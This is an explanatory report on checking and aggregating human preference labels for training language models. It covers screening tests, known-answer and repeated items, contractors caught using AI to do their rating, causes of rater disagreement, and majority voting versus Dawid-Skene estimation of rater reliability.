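where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items come out right. Someone whose true rate is 75% passes about 23% of the time, and someone at 90% passes about 87% of the time. A longer test with the same pass mark separates them much better:

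| | True rate 75% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 17 to pass | 23% pass | 87% pass |
| 100 items, 85 to pass | 1% pass | 96% pass |

The value of the short test also depends on who applies. If 80 of 100 applicants are 75% accurate and the other 20 are 90% accurate, about 18 of the weaker group and about 17 of the stronger group pass, so half of the new raters are below the standard the test was supposed to enforce. With a 100-item test, one weak rater passes alongside 19 strong ones. Retakes undo much of the benefit of screening, since a 75% accurate applicant who can take the 20-item test three times, with new items each time, has a 53% chance of passing at least once.

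Long tests cost money, and they measure how people behave when they know they are being tested. Known-answer items, which are tasks with gold labels mixed in among ordinary ones, avoid both problems. If one task in 20 is a known-answer item, a rater who does 1,000 tasks answers 50 known-answer items during normal work. If the rater's accuracy is 90%, the standard error on those 50 is about four percentage points, and it shrinks as the rater does more tasks.

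In 2019 Scale checked its freelance raters by mixing items with known answers into their work. A few trusted raters labelled many outputs from the original model, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. It removed freelancers who did badly on these items. At first nobody could tell the known-answer items from the rest. But they still came from the original model after training had changed the model's style, so an observant rater could in principle have spotted them, taken care over them, and rushed the others. Ziegler and colleagues do not report that anyone did. A developer can prevent this by making new known-answer items whenever the model changes, but must then pay the trusted raters again.

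Choosing items on which trusted raters agree favours easy items, so a rater can do well on them and still be poor at the hard comparisons. Any false belief that the trusted raters share also becomes a gold label, so the check penalises raters who answer correctly.

### Monitoring raters when there is no answer key

Many comparisons have no clearly correct answer, which makes it hard to tell a careful rater from a lazy one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as a statistical problem. In their model, a rater judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels the same items, the two agree with probability

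P(agree) = 1/2 + cη/2,

where c measures how clear the choices are and how far careful raters and the expert lean the same way. Suppose that on every pair, 77% of careful people, experts included, would choose the same answer. Then c is 4 × 0.27², or about 0.29. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 64.6% of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 61.7% of the time. To tell those two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the expert would have to check almost 3,000 items.

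Liu and colleagues also calculated the lowest risk of error that any method of checking raters could achieve on four public datasets, even if the inspector knew exactly how the population would divide on each pair. On three of them, reducing that risk to a reasonable level would require checking 100 to 500 items per rater. They consider weekly checks on that scale impractical for a rater who labels 1,000 items a week, because a company with enough expert time to do them could have the experts label the data instead. The fourth dataset, where most of the choices were clearer, required far fewer items.

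Their alternative is to show the same rater some items twice. If a careful rater gives the same label on 95% of repeats, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the items does so on 86%. About 110 repeats are then enough to distinguish the two at the same risk of error. The method needs no expert and doesn't penalise raters for unusual tastes.

Repeated items can catch random guessing, but they test reliability, not validity, so a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. Removing inconsistent raters may also help less than expected. In a 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and that dropping low-confidence labels made it worse. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend its money on labels for three different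 pairs rather than on three labels for one pair.

Monitoring also affects how a developer should pay raters. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a quality check with pay that rises steadily with the score on it. Under either scheme, the developer does worse than it would if it could see each rater's effort directly. This loss shrinks as the developer checks more items, n, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the steady scheme. With four times as many checks, the loss falls to a little under half with the bonus and to a quarter with the steady scheme. A careful rater can miss the whole bonus through bad luck in the items checked, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that. Liu and colleagues derived these results mathematically from assumptions about how raters value money and effort, and did not test either scheme on paid raters.

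### Raters who pass the work to an AI model

These checks all assume that raters make the judgements themselves. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two investigations into OpenAI's contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having an AI model do this work for them. One contractor said it happened "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". The evidence comes from internal documents and anonymous contractors, and the article does not give a total.

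Other contractors checked the work for signs of AI use, including repeated words, punctuation typical of AI writing (such as heavy use of dashes), and work finished suspiciously fast. An internal document instructed them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue, and not to tell anyone what had made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. It also banned AI-detection software as unreliable. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

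Most of these clues come from written comments, so a contractor who copies only the AI model's choice, writes the comment personally, and waits a few minutes before submitting would leave little for a reviewer to find. The clues also don't prove by themselves that a rater used AI, since some people write quickly and use dashes often. It is unknown how many honest raters have lost work this way.

Checking agreement rates would not expose the copying and could even reward it. Suppose two raters, each right 75% of the time, make independent mistakes on true-or-false questions. They agree on 62.5% of them. If both start pasting the questions into the same AI model, which is also right 75% of the time and gives both of them the same answers, they agree on every question but are no more accurate than before. The developer still pays both raters, though the second set of answers adds no information.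 Repeated items won't reveal the copying if the model answers consistently, and a good enough model will also pass a screening test and the known-answer items.

Labels copied from an AI model may be more accurate than the rater's own if the model labels more accurately than the rater. But a developer who wanted the model's labels could have generated them directly for far less money, and would have known that they might all contain the same mistakes.

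Another of Cox's sources, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. Repeated items would catch the random choices, but a rater who always picks the worst answer would pass that check by being consistent. Items with known answers should expose such a rater quickly, because choosing the wrong answer every time gives a score far below chance.

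### Raters' own account of the pressure

Raters describe working conditions that make shortcuts tempting. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews, between April and July 2025. The report comes from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which was organising some of these workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, so it is best read as testimony from one side of a dispute. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, so the sample may over-represent those with complaints, and it includes content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI outputs.

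Only 14% of respondents said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. About two-thirds had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker who checked facts all day described having five minutes per task. Others said they lost their pay for a task if they ran over its limit, which penalizes raters who stop to look something up. A fact-checker in Florida complained of hastily written instructions that went through three or four revisions in a row. Revising that quickly leaves no time for retesting, and the resulting labels follow several different sets of rules.

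Two of the complaints directly concern factual accuracy. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. They also quote a rater on Google projects who said that managers told raters to save research time by asking Gemini, Google's AI model, when they didn't know something; OpenAI's contractors could lose their jobs for doing much the same.

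The survey can't show how common these conditions are or how many wrong labels they cause. But its account of time pressure is more credible because in 2019 OpenAI, writing as the customer, had blamed the copied summaries on raters rushing.

### When the researchers are wrong

Like instructions, the revision loop, the screening test and the feedback can all pass on the researchers' mistakes. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's researchers disagreed with raters who preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. In 2020, raters again preferred copied text, giving the first three sentences of news articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summaries 5.54.

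This time the researchers checked individual cases for rater mistakes. In 20 of 143 comparisons, raters scored the copied sentences at least three points above the human-written summary. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it, probably because news sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable. If OpenAI had trained raters until they favoured the human-written summaries, agreement would have gone up and the labels would have got worse. The finding covers only news articles, and mainly the comparisons with the largest score gaps, so it doesn't rule out that the raters in 2019 took shortcuts.

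Screening can favour the wrong person for the same reason. Suppose a researcher writes the gold labels for a true-or-false test from memory and gets 10% of them wrong. An applicant who shares all the researcher's beliefs, including the false ones, scores 100% but is right on only 90% of items. Another applicant looks everything up and is right 95% of the time, but agrees with the researcher on only 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of items. That gives the second applicant only about a 70% chance of scoring at least 17 out of 20. To find out which applicant is the better rater, the developer would have to check the disputed items against something other than the researcher's labels.

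## Why do careful raters still disagree?

Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two raters who understand the instructions and read both answers carefully can still choose differently without either making a mistake.

The example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined individual raters' votes in two public datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. On 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

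### What the disputes are about

Three of the researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded why the raters had disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
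| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

Each column is based on only 50 pairs, so the true figure for length in MultiPref could easily be 25% or 50%. The researchers also disagreed about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). They still conclude that style or an unclear prompt played a part in more than 75% of the disputes, so carelessness is a poor general explanation.

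The row about errors matters most for factual accuracy. In those pairs, some raters may have missed the error, and others may have noticed it but thought it minor.

Experts disagree less on subjects where they can check the answer, but they still disagree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The experts were choosing between whole reports, so two lawyers who agreed on every point of law could still have preferred different reports.

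### How to tell the causes apart

A slip is a label that the rater would withdraw on a second look. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one rater scored the same chatbot reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The reply only repeated the user's words, so the rater probably hadn't read it when giving the 47. Repeating items and including items with known answers exposes slips. Adding raters also helps, because independent slips seldom coincide. If each rater independently slips on one true-or-false item in ten, the majority vote of three raters is wrong on about 3% of items. Wording the question better does little to help a rater who misread the answer.

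Ambiguous prompts lead raters to disagree even when they have read everything correctly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One answer describes what such a server is like, and the other prints a command prompt and asks what to do next. A developer can detect the ambiguity by having raters write down what they think the user wants before they choose. Adding raters would only show which reading is more common. Developers can't remove the ambiguity by rewording what real users type, but they can tell raters whether to reward an answer that picks one reading, covers several, or asks the user which one they meant.

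Raters may also interpret the criterion differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", for example. Repeating items can't reveal this, because that rater is consistent, but interviews can. So can a statistical test that compares groups of raters who otherwise score alike to find items that one group scores differently. The right remedy is better wording, such as a separate question for each quality, because adding raters only averages answers to different questions.

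Some disagreements are only about how close two answers must be to count as a tie. In a test for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68. The researchers had excluded a sixth person, who agreed least with the rest. Instructions could reduce such disagreements by specifying how large a difference must be to count.

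If raters interpret the question the same way, make the same choices when asked again later, and still disagree, the likely cause is taste or values. Adding raters or improving the wording will not make them agree, but adding raters does give a better estimate of how opinion is split. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer, a sample of ten raters can miss that figure by about 30 percentage points, and a sample of 100 by about ten.

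Finally, a rater may have no opinion. Someone who must choose between two equally good replies to "Hello" will choose one anyway. If all raters do this, the vote will be near 50:50, as it would if half of them firmly preferred each reply. Showing the same raters the same item again distinguishes the two cases, because raters with a firm preference will mostly repeat their choice. Adding raters doesn't help, because the vote would stay near 50:50. The only change in wording that helps is adding an option such as "cannot judge".

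### Do the labels express preferences at all?

Survey researchers have known about the last problem for decades. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave practically random answers. Other studies found that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for both problems before deciding how to combine labels.

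They looked for signs of both in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate replies from language models and deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, gave one example for each end of the scale, and told people to use their own values in between.

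Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 of 683 pairs inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Both figures need careful interpretation. The two replies were not identical in more than half of the 136 PRISM pairs, so some of the differences in score may have been justified. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 55% for PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with 20%. In PluriHarms, the researchers expected different scores for four of the seven pairs of prompts. In one of these pairs, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, 106 differed in the direction the researchers considered correct.

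The researchers' closer analysis is more convincing. They looked at 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. They classed 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as failures to read or understand the task, and one as a real but unsettled view.

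The first group includes seven of the eight cases about factual questions. For example, one person gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. "No preference" is an odd way to describe this if the developer wanted to know whether the explanation was correct. The rater may have lacked the knowledge or misread the reply, in which case a source or a second rater could help.

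PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. The scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (17%). One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms" at 100, and a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown at 0. Across all raters, the first wording averaged 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

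### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To find out whether inconsistency changes the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores.

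A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. The researchers split the raters at the median, drew five at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, using a score of 50 as the cutoff.

They report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Their detailed results point to smaller effects. Of the 150 labels, 17 (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to be the two added together. The 13.19 points is the gap between the halves' mean ratings, with the more consistent raters scoring prompts as more harmful. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

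The prompts also make flips more likely than in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases and aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. This variety can also make the ratio misleading. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have widely spread scores within that theme, and may look less consistent than someone who gives every privacy question a 90.

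Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose the 44 PRISM cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how common missing preferences are. To sort them, they had to guess what raters were thinking. The PluriHarms comparison uses seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which prompt in each should score higher. They haven't tested whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Because PRISM gave no guidelines, its inconsistencies may be larger than those that remain under good instructions.

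Developers could not have screened out these raters by background, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Traits were also weak predictors of how harmful a person would find a prompt. In Li and colleagues' analysis, traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while the prompt's content explained 27%.

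### The same rater on another day

A person's judgement can also change between sessions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% if they had first called it "much better" and 59% if they had called it "slightly better". Each person was judging what they wanted to read, so nobody was better placed to decide. The sample is small, so the 68% could be off by ten points or more.

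Agreement can also decline over a long project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign of fatigue. Working speed had no clear relation to agreement.

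The three students agreed less when they labelled the same tweet further apart in time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and exams spread the later work over more days. Alternatively, students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and talking. The evidence comes from three people, and their task was simpler than comparing chatbot answers.

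The effect of answer order is easier to deal with. A developer can show raters some pairs again with the positions swapped and count how often they choose the same position both times. If raters tend to choose the first answer, randomising the order for each rater stops that habit from favouring one model, although the habit still adds noise.

The effects of raters' mood and strain are harder to establish. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that distressing material and poor working conditions may gradually lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The paper gives a set of predictions and a plan for an audit, but it does not measure the effect.

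Their arithmetic shows why the idea would matter if it were true. If a share f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With hypothetical values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53:47, however many raters the developer hires.

Most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material. Little of it comes from people who compare chatbot answers. The planned pilot would look for the emotional style in the outputs of three versions of one public model, but this couldn't show that raters' strain caused the style. To test that, researchers would need either individual raters' histories, which companies hold, or an experiment that changes the conditions under which people rate.

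### What to do with a split vote

A reward model that fits the votes perfectly would give two answers the same score when raters split evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues found that actual reward models fall far short of this. One they trained on combined scores from HelpSteer2 separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every vote instead of the majority made reward models less confident in general, but no better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

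Developers can drop disputed items, as HelpSteer2's original release did with pairs that had high disagreement. When the dispute is about taste, this removes the evidence that people differ, so the model learns only from cases where they agree. Dropping factual disputes can be worse, because it can hide a common mistake. If two raters believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the third has looked it up, their disagreement is the only sign of the error, so it makes more sense to send the item to an expert than to delete it.

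Another option is to give reliable raters more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability with a statistical model that infers the correct label from everyone's votes. They use the estimates to choose the label for each pair, discard pairs that come out as ties, and give the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree. The weight is

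w = ½ [tanh(s / λ) + 1],

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 for large inputs, s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and λ sets how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1 and four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 pair 0.59, so disputed pairs still have a good deal of influence.

The table gives results for one 8-billion-parameter model, trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation. The figures are win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks, with the win rates on the first corrected for length.

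| Labels used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Same, weighted by agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Chosen by estimated reliability, unweighted | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Chosen by estimated reliability and weighted | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting by agreement alone produced almost no gain. Most of the gain came from the new labels, and part of that may come from dropping more pairs as ties, whose share rose from 12% to 29%. Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, the full procedure improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and made four slightly worse. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues had to treat each position in its list of votes as one person. An AI model judges both benchmarks, so the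 gains are not direct evidence that people prefer the answers or that the answers are more accurate.

The procedure assumes that every pair has one true preference. This assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether a drug dose is correct, provided most raters don't share the same false belief. On the necklace question, the procedure could rate someone who consistently likes short answers as unreliable only because they are in the minority.

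The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of votes. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict both an average score for each answer and how much raters' opinions of it vary. In training, they treated a score difference of less than 0.5 between two answers as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. A single score per answer can't distinguish a pair that most raters consider about equal from a pair that divides them. Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of raters should call a tie and almost none should have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should call a tie, while 45% should have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers.

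These models predicted individual raters' choices about as well as ordinary reward models did, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. They were better at recognising disputed pairs, though still not good. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, the best method for each dataset ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance.

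On questions of taste, a developer needs the distribution of ratings to decide whether to follow the majority, offer users a choice, or ask what they want. On questions of fact, the distribution is less useful. If 70% of raters say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and 30% say it isn't, the split is a reason to look up the answer, and the developer should train on that answer rather than on the percentages.

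## When is agreement evidence that a label is true?

When gold labels are missing, many developers use agreement in place of the truth. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes how they treat the majority's answer on each item as a "silver label". An eighteenth-century theorem gives conditions under which this works.

### The argument for voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and that the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. (The group needs an odd number of voters, to avoid ties.)

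The majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters choose between two labels, each with 75% accuracy and independent errors, all three are right on 42.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 42.2%. The majority label is therefore true 84% of the time. This rises to 90% with five raters and 97% with eleven. Agreement is also good evidence under these conditions. All three raters are wrong on 1.6% of items, so a unanimous label is true 96% of the time.

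If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right even less often, on 35% of items. Voting can also lower accuracy when raters differ greatly in skill. Adding two raters who are 60% accurate to one who is 90% accurate lowers the accuracy of the label from 90% to 79%, because the two weaker raters can outvote the better one.

It is harder to make raters independent than to make them competent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that people who vote in secret and never meet can still make correlated errors, because the same things influence them all. For raters, these could be a story they all learned at school, a misleading web page that comes up first in everyone's search, or an unclear instruction.

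*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a misunderstanding of this kind. In 91 cases, the majority of human raters and the majority of three AI models disagreed about the intent of a conversation. The raters had made systematic mistakes. For example, several categories could apply to one conversation, but raters thought they had to choose one, so they labeled some conversations "financial harm" and left out "non-violent crime". Adding raters with the same misunderstanding would have made the wrong majority larger.

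### A mistake that most raters share

A hypothetical set of true-or-false questions shows how much damage a shared error can do. On 80% of the questions, each rater is right 95% of the time. On the other 20%, which touch on a common misconception like the one about the Great Wall, each rater is right only 10% of the time. Within each group of questions, the raters' errors are independent.

| | Ordinary items | Misconception items | All items |
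|---|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Two raters agree | 90.5% | 82% | 88.8% |
| Majority of three is right | 99.3% | 2.8% | 80.0% |
| Majority of five is right | 99.9% | 0.9% | 80.1% |
| All three are right | 85.7% | 0.1% | 68.6% |
| All three are wrong | 0.01% | 72.9% | 14.6% |

Each figure in the last column is 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, of the misconception items. Condorcet's formula gives the majority's accuracy on those items as 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.8%. Across all items, the three raters are all right on 68.6% and all wrong on 14.6%, so the share of unanimous labels that are wrong is 14.6 / (68.6 + 14.6), or about 18%.

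In this example, two raters agree on 89% of items, but the majority of three is right on only 80%. Extra raters make almost no difference, because they push the majority towards the right answer on ordinary items and towards the wrong one on the rest. *Jury Theorems* shows that, in general, the accuracy of a very large group approaches the share of items on which individuals are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are at chance. Even a unanimous vote of ten raters would be wrong 13% of the time in the example. If the same raters, each 78% accurate overall, made their errors independently, a unanimous vote would be wrong about three times in a million.

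A developer who saw 88.8% agreement and assumed the raters were independent would overestimate their accuracy. Two independent raters with accuracy q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.888 gives q = 94%, but the true accuracy is 78%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two sources of false agreement. For two raters with the same error rate e, the formula becomes

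P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, e is 22% and ρ is about 0.67. Chance overlap accounts for 4.8% of items and the correlation for another 11.6%.

Hiring raters from varied backgrounds is one way to try to lower ρ in the formula, but it may not be enough. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on AI models that judged whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, so more varied pairs were not always better. These results may not hold for human raters.

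In data from human raters, majority voting also improved accuracy less than Condorcet's theorem would predict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Individual accuracy was 75.1%, and majority voting raised it to 80.6%, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Applying Condorcet's formula to their average, which Jain and colleagues do not do, gives roughly 90% for independent raters of equal accuracy, or slightly less if some sentences got fewer ratings. The comparison is rough, partly because they counted every tie as "inaccurate".

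Either shared errors or uneven question difficulty could explain the gap. If raters all know the answers to the same half of the questions and guess on the rest, each of them is right 75% of the time, and so is the majority, however many raters vote, even though none of them holds a false belief. Both causes are probably at work. Looking at the individual votes could help separate them, because guessing in a large group mostly produces narrow wrong majorities, while a shared misconception produces lopsided ones.

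### Estimating who is reliable

A developer can try to work out which raters are reliable instead of counting every vote equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Huang and colleagues used a version of it to choose labels for preference data.

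The Dawid–Skene model estimates how common each true label is, how often each rater gives each label when a particular label is true, and the probability of each possible label for every item. Separate error rates matter because one rater may miss many false claims while another flags too many true ones. A typical calculation goes like this:

1. Treat the majority label on each item as provisionally true.
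2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the share of claims that are false by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if the claim were false. It then does the same calculation for "true" and divides each result by the sum of the two to get the probabilities that the claim is false and that it is true.

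Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example that works equally well for factual claims. Suppose 20% of claims are false. Two raters mark a claim false and a third marks it true. The first two catch 75% and 65% of false claims, but they also wrongly flag 40% and 30% of true ones. The third catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%. The two products are

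false: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

true: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The claim therefore has an 89% chance of being true, although two of the three raters called it false.

When its assumptions hold, Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms, including a few who were usually wrong. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. In a separate test without the usually wrong raters, and with errors equally common on positive and negative items, the advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

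Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to labels from real crowd workers, who chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. For 42 of 45 words, the model assigned a probability above 99% to at least 80% of the labels, even though trained students had often disagreed about the same words. Those probabilities measure the model's confidence, not how often the labels matched an independent answer.

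### Why the model can mistake a misconception for the truth

The standard model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that this assumption makes it possible to estimate raters' accuracy without gold labels, if at least three of them are informative. The estimates can be wrong, however, when raters make the same mistakes.

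Return to the misconception example, but replace one of the three raters with an expert who is always right. Assume that half the claims are true and that errors are equally common on true and false claims. For any two raters with accuracies q₁ and q₂, independence would imply

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

The two ordinary raters agree with each other on 88.8% of items, and each agrees with the expert on 78%. The three pairs of raters give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the raters do better than chance, the solution is 94% for each ordinary rater and 82% for the expert. The real accuracies are 78% for each ordinary rater and 100% for the expert.

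The model reverses the ranking because the expert's correct answers on misconception items look like mistakes. When both ordinary raters disagree with the expert, the model assigns their answer a probability of about 98%, though that answer is wrong every time.

Adding raters does not necessarily fix this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, even if each judge does better than chance. In the same setting, a method given the correlations between errors can approach perfect accuracy. But a developer rarely knows these correlations and has to estimate them from the same votes.

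Researchers who evaluate medical tests face a similar problem. *Latent Class Analysis*, on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that estimates of test accuracy change substantially with the assumptions made about correlated errors. With ten or fewer tests, researchers typically can't tell from the data which of two common assumptions is right. Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates. Even so, the model worked much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard, so its weakness doesn't justify going back to trusting a single ordinary rater.

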